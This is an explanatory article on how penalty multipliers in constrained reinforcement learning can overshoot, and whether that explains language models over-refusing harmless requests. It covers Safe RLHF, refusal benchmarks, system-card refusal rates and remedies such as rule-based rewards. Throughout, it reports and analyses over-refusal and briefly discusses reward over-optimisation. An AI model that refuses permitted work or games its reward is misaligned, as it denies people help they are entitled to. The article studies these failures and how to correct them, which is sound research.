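The number τ also caps the multiplier, so the limit can't be enforced if τ is below λ\*. A larger τ lets the robot use more of its allowance. If λ\* is 1, the cost settles 0.2 below the limit with τ = 5 and 0.01 below it with τ = 100. But a very large τ, like a strong quadratic penalty, could teach an untrained robot that is over the limit to stand still.

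Yang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds per task. They also gave robots close to the limit a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect cost. The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets.

| Robot and cost limit | Basic update with TRPO | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,307 (259) | 1,342 (239) |
| Walker, 333 | 2,785 (295) | 3,572 (313) |
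| Ant, 465 | 3,444 (467) | 3,752 (449) |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,303 (515) | 3,747 (432) |

The preemptive penalty met every limit on average and earned more reward than the basic update in all four tasks, so its safety didn't come from inactivity. However, the gains for Hopper and HalfCheetah are well within the uncertainty of the basic update's results. The limits were also fairly loose, at half the cost of an agent trained without one. Such an agent exceeds the limit d by exactly d, so by the unwinding formula, λ needs no more updates to fall than it took to rise. A limit of 5 or 1, as in the worked example, would be a much harder test because the violation there is 19 or 99 times the limit.

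## Do multipliers overreact when language models are trained under constraints?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. A *KL penalty* discourages the language model from drifting too far from its original version.

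Language model training becomes a constrained problem when a separate *cost model* scores how harmful each answer is and the average cost must stay within a limit. Refusing to answer is usually safe but rarely helpful, so it is the equivalent of doing nothing. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that it is easy to get a policy that refuses potentially unsafe requests if usefulness doesn't matter.

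The threshold at which inaction wins carries over with a small change, because a refusal can have a reward and a cost of its own. For a given request, answering scores higher than refusing as long as

λ < (R_answer − R_refusal)/(C_answer − C_refusal).

Suppose an answer earns 8 more units of reward than a refusal. If the request is dangerous and the cost model scores the answer 10 units higher than the refusal, refusing becomes better once λ exceeds 0.8. If the request is harmless and the difference in cost is only 1 unit, λ must exceed 8. If the answer's cost is no higher than the refusal's, no multiplier makes refusing better. An oversized λ therefore leads to refusals of harmless requests only where the cost model gives a refusal a lower cost than a good answer.

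No study appears to show that early violations made a language model refuse harmless requests for the rest of its training. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from how these multipliers work and from problems that researchers mention while describing their methods.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained training to RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. Crowdworkers ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels pushed the cost model's scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

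Safe answers have negative costs, so λ can fall even when the limit is zero, which it can't do in the robot tasks. But the cost model also learned from rankings, so it may give a lower cost to the more cautious of two safe answers. That could make a refusal look slightly safer than a good answer to a harmless question, which is the condition under which a large λ does damage.

The multiplier follows an unusual rule. In the notation used here, with α as the step size,

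ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d).

This is the basic gradient rule applied to the logarithm of λ. If z = ln λ, the penalty term is e^z(J_C − d), and its slope with respect to z is λ(J_C − d). A larger λ therefore takes larger steps. For small steps, λ changes at the rate

λ′ = αλ²(J_C − d),

so 1/λ changes at the rate −α(J_C − d). The running total of violations is still there, but it now determines 1/λ instead of λ. If the violation stays at v, then 1/λ reaches zero after about 1/(αλ_0v) updates, and λ grows without bound as it approaches that point.

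The next table uses the starting value (λ_0 = 1) and step size (α = 0.04) from the third round of Safe RLHF, with an invented violation of 5.

| Updates | λ under the basic rule | λ under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 7 | 2.4 | about 1,750 |

A program that uses this rule needs a cap on λ, unless violations are small or end quickly.

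λ also falls quickly from a high value. If the cost drops to 5 below the limit after the fifth update, λ goes from 6.3 to 1.8 in one update and is below 1 after three. The basic rule would need five updates to get from 2 back to 1. The logarithmic rule can overshoot much further, but λ spends less time near its peak. (The program estimates cost with a moving average, which delays both the rise and the fall.)

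The same rule also makes λ change slowly when it is small. After 100 updates at 5 below the limit, λ falls from 1 to about 0.05, and a violation of 5 then takes about 100 updates to bring it back to 1. Under the basic rule, λ would have stopped at zero and would need only five updates to return to 1. The longer the policy stays below the limit, the longer λ therefore takes to recover once violations begin. If this rule has a lasting bias, it is probably towards too little penalty late in training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that handle images as well as text, uses the same update.

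### Did the model become too cautious?

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected answers from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also wrote prompts that tricked the model into giving harmful answers. The first round used a cost limit of 0 and a step size of 0.01. The later rounds used a tighter limit of −3 and a larger step size of 0.04.

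The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original. Its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons with the original.

A model that refused everything would be unlikely to gain that much helpfulness, so these runs did not end in inaction collapse. A milder increase in refusals is harder to rule out because Dai and colleagues report no refusal rate. Their evaluation prompts also came partly from the harm categories and the red-team attacks, so the averages are weak evidence of how the models handled harmless requests.

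An example from Dai and colleagues shows how a model can come to refuse more questions. Asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed some, while the third-round model declined on the grounds that restricting education is wrong. Dai and colleagues count the earlier answer as a successful attack, though a student preparing for a debate might ask the same question. The refusal may reflect what the crowdworkers labelled as harmful, so it isn't evidence that λ was too high.

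Safe RLHF also compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred those from the model trained with the adaptive multiplier. A weight of 5 throughout training is therefore enough to make this model less helpful. A short overshoot to 5 might not have the same effect, since the model could recover once λ came down.

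Dai and colleagues plotted λ alongside the moving average of cost for the first round, and report that λ shrinks when the model meets the limit. By the third round, the model was already safe enough that training mostly preserved its safety instead of increasing it. Both observations fit a multiplier that falls soon enough after the limit is met, and neither suggests windup.

Several features of the training probably help. Alpaca-7B could already answer questions, whereas an untrained robot has to learn its task under the penalty. Training also included ordinary instructions paired with good answers. Dai and colleagues gave these examples a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, and the weight doesn't shrink when λ grows. A model that began refusing ordinary instructions would do worse on these examples, so they kept training it to answer even while the penalty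 was high.

The KL penalty offers limited protection against a policy learning to refuse everything. The program divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ but splits the KL penalty between them so that its strength stays at 0.05 per unit of KL distance, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 1% of the time. A policy that always refuses it would be ln 100, or about 4.6 units, away from the original model, for a penalty of 0.23. At a high λ, a difference of 1 in the cost model's score would easily outweigh that penalty.

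### Multipliers that stay high for too long

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to try to stop *over-optimisation* rather than to prevent harm. Over-optimisation occurs when a model's score keeps rising after the quality of its text has started to fall. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the line matched a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the right intent, such as asking a question. They used other automatic measures in place of human judgement of quality.

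The researchers first found the point beyond which raising the two scores made the text worse, and used it as a target. In their best version, the model had to reach both targets while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. This version did better than ordinary training with tuned fixed weights, and held up better when training ran three times as long.

Inaction in this set-up means leaving GPT-2 unchanged, which keeps its distance from the original model at zero. The multipliers weight the scores, so a multiplier that is too large pushes the model away from inaction and past its targets. The experiment is informative about how multipliers behave in RLHF, but a failure here wouldn't look like refusal.

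To keep training stable, Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a squashing function. They used a sigmoid, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1. When the score had to equal its target, they used a tanh instead, which keeps the weight between −1 and 1. They found that the weights could become "sticky" and stay high after the model had met a constraint. Reducing the momentum in the multiplier's optimiser to 0.1 or less helped, which agrees with Sohrabi and colleagues' finding that momentum delays the multiplier's fall.

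Another problem arose at the start of training. The networks that predict future reward were still inaccurate, so a satisfied constraint could be counted as broken, or the reverse, and the multipliers then gave the scores the wrong weights. Replacing the predictions with the rewards the model actually received fixed this. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to an early error setting a multiplier wrongly, but the reported harm was slower learning, not a lasting failure.

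A version that maximised the scores under upper limits oscillated, much like the walking robot in *ReLOAD*. In one run, the multipliers and the scores swung widely throughout training.

The tanh version caused problems again in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline for its own method, with Alpaca-7B as the language model. Large batches meant relatively few training steps, and the tanh slowed the multipliers, so they stayed high for too long after the model met the constraint and low for too long after the model broke it. Dai, Chen and colleagues replaced the tanh with plain clipping between −1 and 1.

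The delay comes from the slope of the tanh. The weight is w = tanh ξ, where ξ is the number the program adjusts. The slope is 1 − w², which is 1 when w is zero but only 0.02 when w is 0.99. The gradient rule makes each step in ξ proportional to this slope. When w is 0.99, the steps in ξ are therefore small, and the weight moves by only 2% of each one. If the model is far enough past its target to move a clipped multiplier by 0.1 per update, the clipped multiplier falls from 0.99 to zero in 10 updates, while the tanh version takes about 260.

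This delay comes from the flat ends of the curve, whereas windup comes from a large sum of past violations. Clipping keeps the weight within the same bounds and, like a cap on the memory in PID control, lets it start falling at once.

This observation comes from a few sentences describing a baseline, which don't report how long the multiplier stayed high. The multiplier also weighted a reward-model score, not harm. The observation shows that a multiplier in RLHF can stay high after the violation that raised it has ended, but it gives no reason to think that this made the model refuse. Even with clipping, the constrained baseline remained unstable, and its answer length varied unpredictably during training.

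### An adaptive penalty that forgets the size of violations

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that many RLHF programs already contain an adaptive multiplier, because they adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training. Write K for the model's distance from its original version and K_0 for the target. The usual rule is

e = (K − K_0)/K_0, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2,

β ← β(1 + ηe),

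where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is too high, the model stays close to where it started, which is again a form of inaction.

Under this rule, β changes by the same amount whether the distance is ten times the target or 20% above it. With η = 0.1, β rises by at most 2% per update, and it can fall by 2% per update once the distance is 20% below the target. Undoing twenty updates far above the target takes about twenty updates below it. In the robot example, where the rule uses the full size of the violation, it took 60 updates or more.

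Clipping the violation the same way in a robot's multiplier update would remove most of that difference for any limit above zero. It would also slow the response to serious violations, since β needs 35 updates to double when η is 0.1. A slower response may be acceptable when a language model drifts from its original version, but less so when a robot hits obstacles.

### Changing what the penalty responds to

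A limit on average cost can make a language model too cautious on some prompts and too permissive on others. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two prompts whose answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although its second answer is unsafe. They call this *safety compensation*. Needlessly cautious answers can offset harmful ones, and λ does not reflect either problem because it responds only to the average.

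In one experiment in the RePO paper, the model already met the limit on average, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. RePO counts every negative cost as zero, so a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. With RePO, the number of unsafe answers fell.

RePO sorts each batch by safety. Safe answers train on reward alone, and unsafe answers train on (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ). A high λ therefore makes cost outweigh reward only for unsafe answers, whereas in Safe RLHF it does so on every prompt. A safe answer to a harmless request keeps the full reward signal, and small cost differences between safe answers can no longer make a refusal look better than a good answer.

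Because the cost can't be negative, under the basic rule λ could rise but never fall, as for a robot with a limit of zero. RePO restricts where a large λ acts, so a large λ should do less harm. The harm could still be serious for borderline requests, where the model often gives unsafe answers and refusing is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Peng and colleagues report that RePO made Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B safer without making them less helpful.

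*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) drops the adaptive multiplier altogether. It uses a fixed weight λ and the penalty

λ·max(0, J_C − d),

so the penalty acts only while the average cost is above the limit. One of the paper's reasons is that the guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover only the average over training.

This penalty doesn't depend on past violations, so it drops to zero as soon as the model becomes safe. The fixed weights that Dai, Pan and colleagues tested kept acting below the limit, which may be why the large ones did so much damage. As with a cap, the weight has to be above λ\* for the limit to hold. But a very large λ could push the model into refusing before the penalty switches off, and then only the reward could train it to stop refusing.

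A hard cap can produce similar behaviour. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a language model with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project and keeps the multiplier between zero and a maximum. It takes a series of steps on the multiplier before each policy update. While the policy is fixed, the measured violation doesn't depend on the multiplier, so every step moves it in the same direction. With enough steps, the multiplier reaches zero or the maximum regardless of earlier violations. The experiment tracks whether the training objective converges, so it gives no direct information about refusals.

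*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adaptive multiplier but stabilizes it with optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier, as in *ReLOAD*. This addresses cycling, but if a model has stopped trying to answer certain requests, the optimistic update would still have nothing to extrapolate from.

### Choosing the multiplier before changing the model

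RLHF has one advantage over robot training that makes the lag between policy and multiplier avoidable. With a KL penalty, mathematicians can write down the best policy for any λ. It multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by

exp((R − λC)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, where R and C are the answer's reward and cost and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

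*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this formula to find λ without training the language model. Substituting the best policy into the Lagrangian gives D(λ), the convex function from the discussion of convergence proofs, whose slope is d − J_C. Finding λ\* then only requires minimising D over a single number. At each step, J_C is the cost of the best policy for the current λ, rather than of a policy still adapting to earlier values, so early violations don't accumulate.

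Suppose the original model answers a request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, answering gives 2 more reward and 2 more cost than refusing, and β is 1. The adjusted model answers 90% of the time at λ = 1, 55% at λ = 2 and 14% at λ = 3. The share of requests it answers falls gradually, unlike the abrupt switch of the robot that could only move or stand still. A smaller β makes the fall sharper.

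The method depends on accurate reward and cost scores, and a cost model that rates refusals as safer than harmless answers would still lead to unnecessary refusals. But the language model's parameters stay frozen, so if λ is too high, the designer can lower it and the model will immediately answer again.

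## Is over-refusal in language models the same failure?

A model over-refuses when it declines a request that it could have answered safely. Versions of Meta's Llama 2 have refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. According to the definition that *OR-Bench* (2024) adopts from Meta, OpenAI and Google, a model should also answer a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them.

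Models over-refuse some kinds of request far more than others, and most evidence about the causes comes from models trained without an adaptive multiplier.

### How benchmarks count refusals

*XSTest* (2023) has 250 harmless prompts and 200 dangerous ones. Many of the harmless prompts share a word with a dangerous one, like "kill" in the question about Python. The dangerous prompts are a check, because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%.

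*OR-Bench* is much larger because language models write the prompts. One model produces toxic requests and rewrites them as harmless requests that look similar, and other models then discard any that still seem unsafe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Most models that refused more of the toxic prompts also refused more of the harmless ones.

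Counting refusals takes some judgement. *OR-Bench* distinguishes direct refusals from indirect ones, in which the model offers an alternative without answering the question. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts both, along with any refusal of a harmless task, even if the text the model has to work on is harmful. Under that rule, a model that won't translate a threatening letter has over-refused. Someone who thinks the letter's content justifies refusing would get a lower over-refusal rate from the same answers.

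Refusals are harder to interpret in agents, which use tools such as a file system or an email account. An agent may decline because it considers the task harmful or because it lacks the tool it needs, and only the first is caution. A simple count of refusals would not separate the two, so *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason the model gives. For harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the figures were 84% for harm alone, 12% for both reasons, and under 2% for missing tools alone.

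*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents over many turns. In its control episodes, a second language model plays an employee who makes a legitimate request, answers questions, and cooperates if the agent needs someone's approval. An agent that stops to ask for approval hasn't necessarily refused. It would look unhelpful in a single-turn test, but in these episodes it can get the approval and finish the job.

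### Refusal rates in 2026

The newest Claude models refuse very few harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in seven languages covering 16 sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran the tests through its developer API without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and again with the system prompt of its app, claude.ai. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely.

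| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% |

Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests and did worst on harmful ones, but Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both kinds of request, so these figures don't show a simple trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, also describes over-refusal as rare.

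OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models in the same two ways. It reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests or add needless or judgemental caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely.

These low rates can't be compared with the 38% from *XSTest* because the prompts are different. Refusal rates vary a lot by subject even within one set of tests. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political prompts on the API and Mythos 5 refused 5.1%, although both models almost never refused the harmless requests in the general test.

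In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), researchers asked models to answer as people of various backgrounds. The models wrongly refused 14.68% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, 5.64% of requests to judge how polite a text was, and 1.37% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. These are averages over several model families, and individual models varied widely.

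To test agents, Anthropic used 61 permitted security tasks, such as analysing the results of a penetration test, and 61 malicious ones. Each model attempted every task ten times in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of the permitted tasks, Opus 5 with 99.7%, Mythos 5 with 99.0% and Sonnet 5 with 96.9%. These differences are unreliable because there were so few distinct tasks. Mythos 5.1 would have scored the same 98.4% if it had failed one task all ten times and helped with every other.

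These tests show a trade-off more clearly. Opus 5 helped most with permitted tasks but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones, while the other three models refused about 90%. Anthropic found the same pattern for Opus 5.5, which helped with the most permitted tasks of the models tested and refused the fewest malicious ones. Sonnet 5, by contrast, refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also over-refuses more. Still, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious tasks, and Sonnet 5 failed on three times as many permitted ones as Mythos 5 did. A model can therefore be as strict as Sonnet 5 on malicious tasks without refusing as much legitimate work.

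All these figures describe the models without the separate filters that Anthropic adds when it deploys them. Those filters can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered, and they block far more requests than the models refuse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 on its index of ten tests, about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's own test without the filters, Fable 5 refused one harmless request in ten thousand.

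### Why trained models refuse harmless requests

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) gives an early account of the problem. It describes models that gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they told a user who expressed mild unhappiness to seek therapy.

The researchers attribute over-refusal to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of two replies. A model could score well on these prompts just by recognising them and saying it couldn't answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The model also learned from these comparisons what to avoid, but not what a very good reply to a difficult request looks like.

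*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper from Anthropic, says more directly that the evasiveness arose because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. It also reports that after one objectionable question, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Although this sounds like windup, the evasiveness persisted because of the conversation's text, and starting a new conversation would have cleared it.

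In the 2023 paper *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and varied the number of added examples of safe replies to unsafe requests from 100 to 2,000. A few hundred examples made the models much safer. With more, the models increasingly refused harmless prompts that looked like unsafe ones.

Meta's researchers did the same on a larger scale for the *Llama 2* report. They trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples. On ordinary prompts, wrongful refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts, such as one asking for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack, they rose from 15% to 27%.

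Safety examples made up at most a tenth of the training data in both experiments, so they didn't outweigh everything else the way a penalty multiplier of 15 would. Yet they had a large effect on borderline prompts and almost none on ordinary ones.

Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of prompts that look alike, and a share q of them are dangerous. A useful answer to a harmless prompt earns 1, an answer to a dangerous one loses P, and a refusal earns 0. Answering every prompt in the group earns (1 − q) − qP on average, so refusing them all is better when

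q > 1/(1 + P).

With a penalty of P = 9, the model should refuse the whole group once the share of dangerous prompts in it, q, exceeds 10%. With P = 99, the threshold falls to 1%. Safety examples raise q in the groups they resemble and hardly affect the rest. In supervised training, there is no penalty P and the model imitates the mix of examples, so it refuses roughly a share q of the group's prompts.

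*XSTest* calls the result lexical overfitting: models react too strongly to certain words. In the calculation, a model that reacts to "kill" puts questions about murder and questions about Python in one group. Developers can lower q by adding harmless prompts with the same words, or the model can learn to separate the two kinds of question. Better language understanding should help the model separate them, which may partly explain why newer models refuse so little, although their developers have also changed the training data and the rewards.

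The system prompt can also affect how often a model refuses. All four models in the table above refused more harmless requests on claude.ai than on the API, with Sonnet 5's rate rising from 0.59% to 1.54%. A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so training alone can't explain the difference. *XSTest* had already found that system prompts can steer models towards or away from refusing, but not consistently enough to guarantee that they refuse unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones.

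### What the two failures have in common

Refusing, like standing still, is always available and nearly always within the limit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things Claude must never do and notes that Claude can always obey all of these prohibitions at once by refusing.

The penalty can also outweigh the reward in much the same way, even where nothing adapts. When Meta's researchers trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning, they had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and combined them by a fixed rule:

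reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a tag for possible danger or the safety score is below 0.15;

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness does not affect the reward, as if λ were infinite. A refusal that scores even slightly higher on safety than a careful, useful answer therefore earns more reward, however much more helpful the answer is. If a harmless prompt is tagged by mistake, training does not reward the model for answering it helpfully. This is an extreme form of the threshold at which inaction earns the most reward, and it applies throughout training.

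The model can then keep refusing because it rarely tries anything else. Many training programs sample several answers to the same prompt and reward each one relative to the others. If the model refuses a prompt 98% of the time, a group of 16 answers will be all refusals about 72% of the time. If those refusals all get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, just as a motionless robot learns nothing from a batch of identical episodes.

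The language model is in a better position than the robot, though, because it also trains on prompts that it answers, and what it learns from them can carry over to the ones it refuses. It usually still has the skill to answer those, too. Someone who rewords the question about Python may get a good answer, whereas a robot that stopped moving before it learned to drive never gained the skill.

### Where the comparison breaks down

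Windup needs something that accumulates. In the Anthropic work of 2022, a single preference model scored the answers, and its scores didn't depend on how many harmful answers the model had given earlier in training. Llama 2's rule didn't take past violations into account either, and the models of Bianchi and colleagues were trained with no penalty at all. All of these models over-refused. This is strong evidence that over-refusal doesn't require a runaway multiplier, though it doesn't rule one out as another cause. Safe RLHF and its successors do have adaptive multipliers, but their published results don't settle whether a runaway multiplier can cause over-refusal.

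The largest developers reveal little about how they weigh safety against helpfulness. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes the later stages of training only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they included an adaptive penalty. If they did, the model still didn't end up in anything like inaction collapse, since its refusal rate was between 0% and 0.34%.

Over-refusal could have the same cause as inaction collapse, even though it depends on the prompt and inaction collapse affects everything a robot does. The multiplier at which refusing scores better than answering varies from prompt to prompt, so a moderate overshoot would lead the model to refuse borderline requests and answer ordinary ones. The Llama 2 experiment found the same pattern with a fixed mixture of data, so the pattern of refusals alone cannot distinguish the two causes.

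Comparing models with different training histories would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose two models train on the same data and end with the same penalty, but one gave many more harmful answers at the start. If over-refusal comes from the data, both should end up refusing about equally often. If it comes from windup, the model with the bad start should refuse more, at least until its multiplier has come down. None of the studies above made this comparison.

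Refusals caused by filters are a separate issue. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. When those safeguards block a request that Mythos would have answered, the refusal doesn't come from what the policy learned, so developers can change it by adjusting the filter, without retraining the model.

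Some refusals also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to decline a wider range of requests from users whom the company's systems flag as potentially high risk. A flagged user with honest intentions will see more over-refusal, even though the model is doing what its developers wanted.

### Making refusal count as a failure

If a refusal scores well on every sensitive prompt, the obvious remedy is to give it a low score where the model should have answered. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) does this. Developers first specified the ideal response to each kind of request, which could be a firm refusal, a gentle refusal with some support, or a full answer. A language model then checks each response against short statements, for instance that it refuses, sounds judgemental or contains forbidden content.

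The total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_nφ_n,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model, each φ says how far a statement is true of the response, and the weights w fix how much each statement matters. The researchers fit the weights before reinforcement learning starts, so that good responses to each kind of request outscore bad ones. Refusing a harmless request then lowers the score, while refusing a dangerous one raises it.

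They measured success with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of how often the model avoided unsafe answers and how often it avoided over-refusing. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the first, 0% on the second and an F1 score of zero. The rule-based method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings, which was about as safe but over-refused much more.

OpenAI introduced a training method called *safe-completions* with GPT-5 in 2025. Training a model to choose between answering and refusing works well for openly malicious prompts, but badly for subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. Safe-completion training judges the output instead of the user's intent. It penalizes outputs that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for serious violations, and rewards all other outputs according to how helpful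 they are. A refusal can earn some of this reward if it gives a reason and offers a useful alternative, but a bare refusal earns little.

As in RePO, once answers are safe enough, only their usefulness counts. In OpenAI's comparisons, the new training made models more helpful and their remaining safety failures less severe.

Both methods resemble the success rule that Roy and colleagues used to stop their video game agents from settling into trivial behaviour. But the weight on success adapted during training, while the weights in rule-based rewards are fixed by the researchers. If a weight is too small to overcome the safety penalty on some type of prompt, the model will keep refusing those prompts and no part of the training will correct it.

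A developer could put a constraint on over-refusal, for example by requiring the model to refuse at most 1% of a set of harmless prompts, with a multiplier that rises whenever it refuses more. As with the success rule, the target has to be achievable. It may not be if the cost model wrongly treats some of those prompts as dangerous, so the developer would have to correct those mistakes first.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution states the same idea as a principle. It says that being too cautious is just as real a risk as doing harm, and that failing to help usually has a downside, though sometimes one worth accepting. It also says that refusing never violates its absolute prohibitions but can still be wrong for other reasons. The published figures don't show how much this principle changed the rates above, because Anthropic doesn't compare models trained with and without it.

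### When over-refusal is worth its price

Some people would object that a few refused recipes hardly matter beside one successful attack. The calculation is simple. Let p be the probability that a request comes from someone who will do harm with the answer, H the harm, and B the benefit of the answer to an honest user. Refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)B.

If the harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit, refusing is right whenever the chance of misuse, p, is above about 0.01%. A model should then refuse a request that one asker in 5,000 would misuse, even though the other 4,999 are honest. This refusal is the correct solution under a strict limit, and a better rule for the multiplier wouldn't help.

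Developers do reason this way about cybersecurity. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI accepts that honest users will run into them. It says it is starting conservatively and will relax the safeguards later. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it says the filters will block some harmless uses.

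The argument depends on H and B, however, and both are easy to misjudge. H should include only the harm that the answer adds. If an attacker can find the same information in a textbook, H is small even if the attack would be terrible. B may be larger than it looks, because a security engineer who gets a refusal may leave a flaw unrepaired. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the balance of H and B differs between the two cases.

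Developers can also make refusals less harmful to honest users. When a filter blocks a prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol, users can easily retry it on a less capable model, and Claude Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An honest user then loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. A robot that could hand a risky stretch of floor to a slower but safer robot would have a similar advantage.

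Even if some over-refusal is justified, the current amount may not be. Anthropic designed the filters for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to stop the same dangerous exchanges, but the Fable 5.1 filters block much less harmless defensive programming, and they got the top score in Anthropic's test of how many harmful examples they catch. At least some of Fable 5's extra refusals were therefore unnecessary. The argument for some over-refusal also doesn't justify refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon, where p and H are both practically zero.

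### An experiment that would test the parallel

To find out whether windup can cause over-refusal, researchers would have to vary the early violations and the rule for the multiplier while keeping the data fixed. They could start with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project and use a small open model as the policy.

The researchers start with a check that takes little work. They write good answers and refusals for the harmless prompts in *XSTest* and score both with the cost model. If the refusals don't get lower costs than the good answers, a large λ can't be causing the over-refusal, and the researchers need a different cost model before they continue.

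Reordering the prompts changes the early violations without changing the data. In one version, the prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers all come at the start of training. In the other, they are spread evenly over the first half. The second half is identical in both, and long enough for λ to come back down. Each version runs with four rules for λ: a fixed value taken from a sweep, the basic update, the logarithmic update of Safe RLHF, and PI control. With five seeds per combination, that makes 40 runs.

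The runs with a fixed λ are the control. The order of the prompts may affect what a model learns even if the penalty never changes, and these runs measure that effect. Only an additional effect under the adaptive rules would be evidence of windup.

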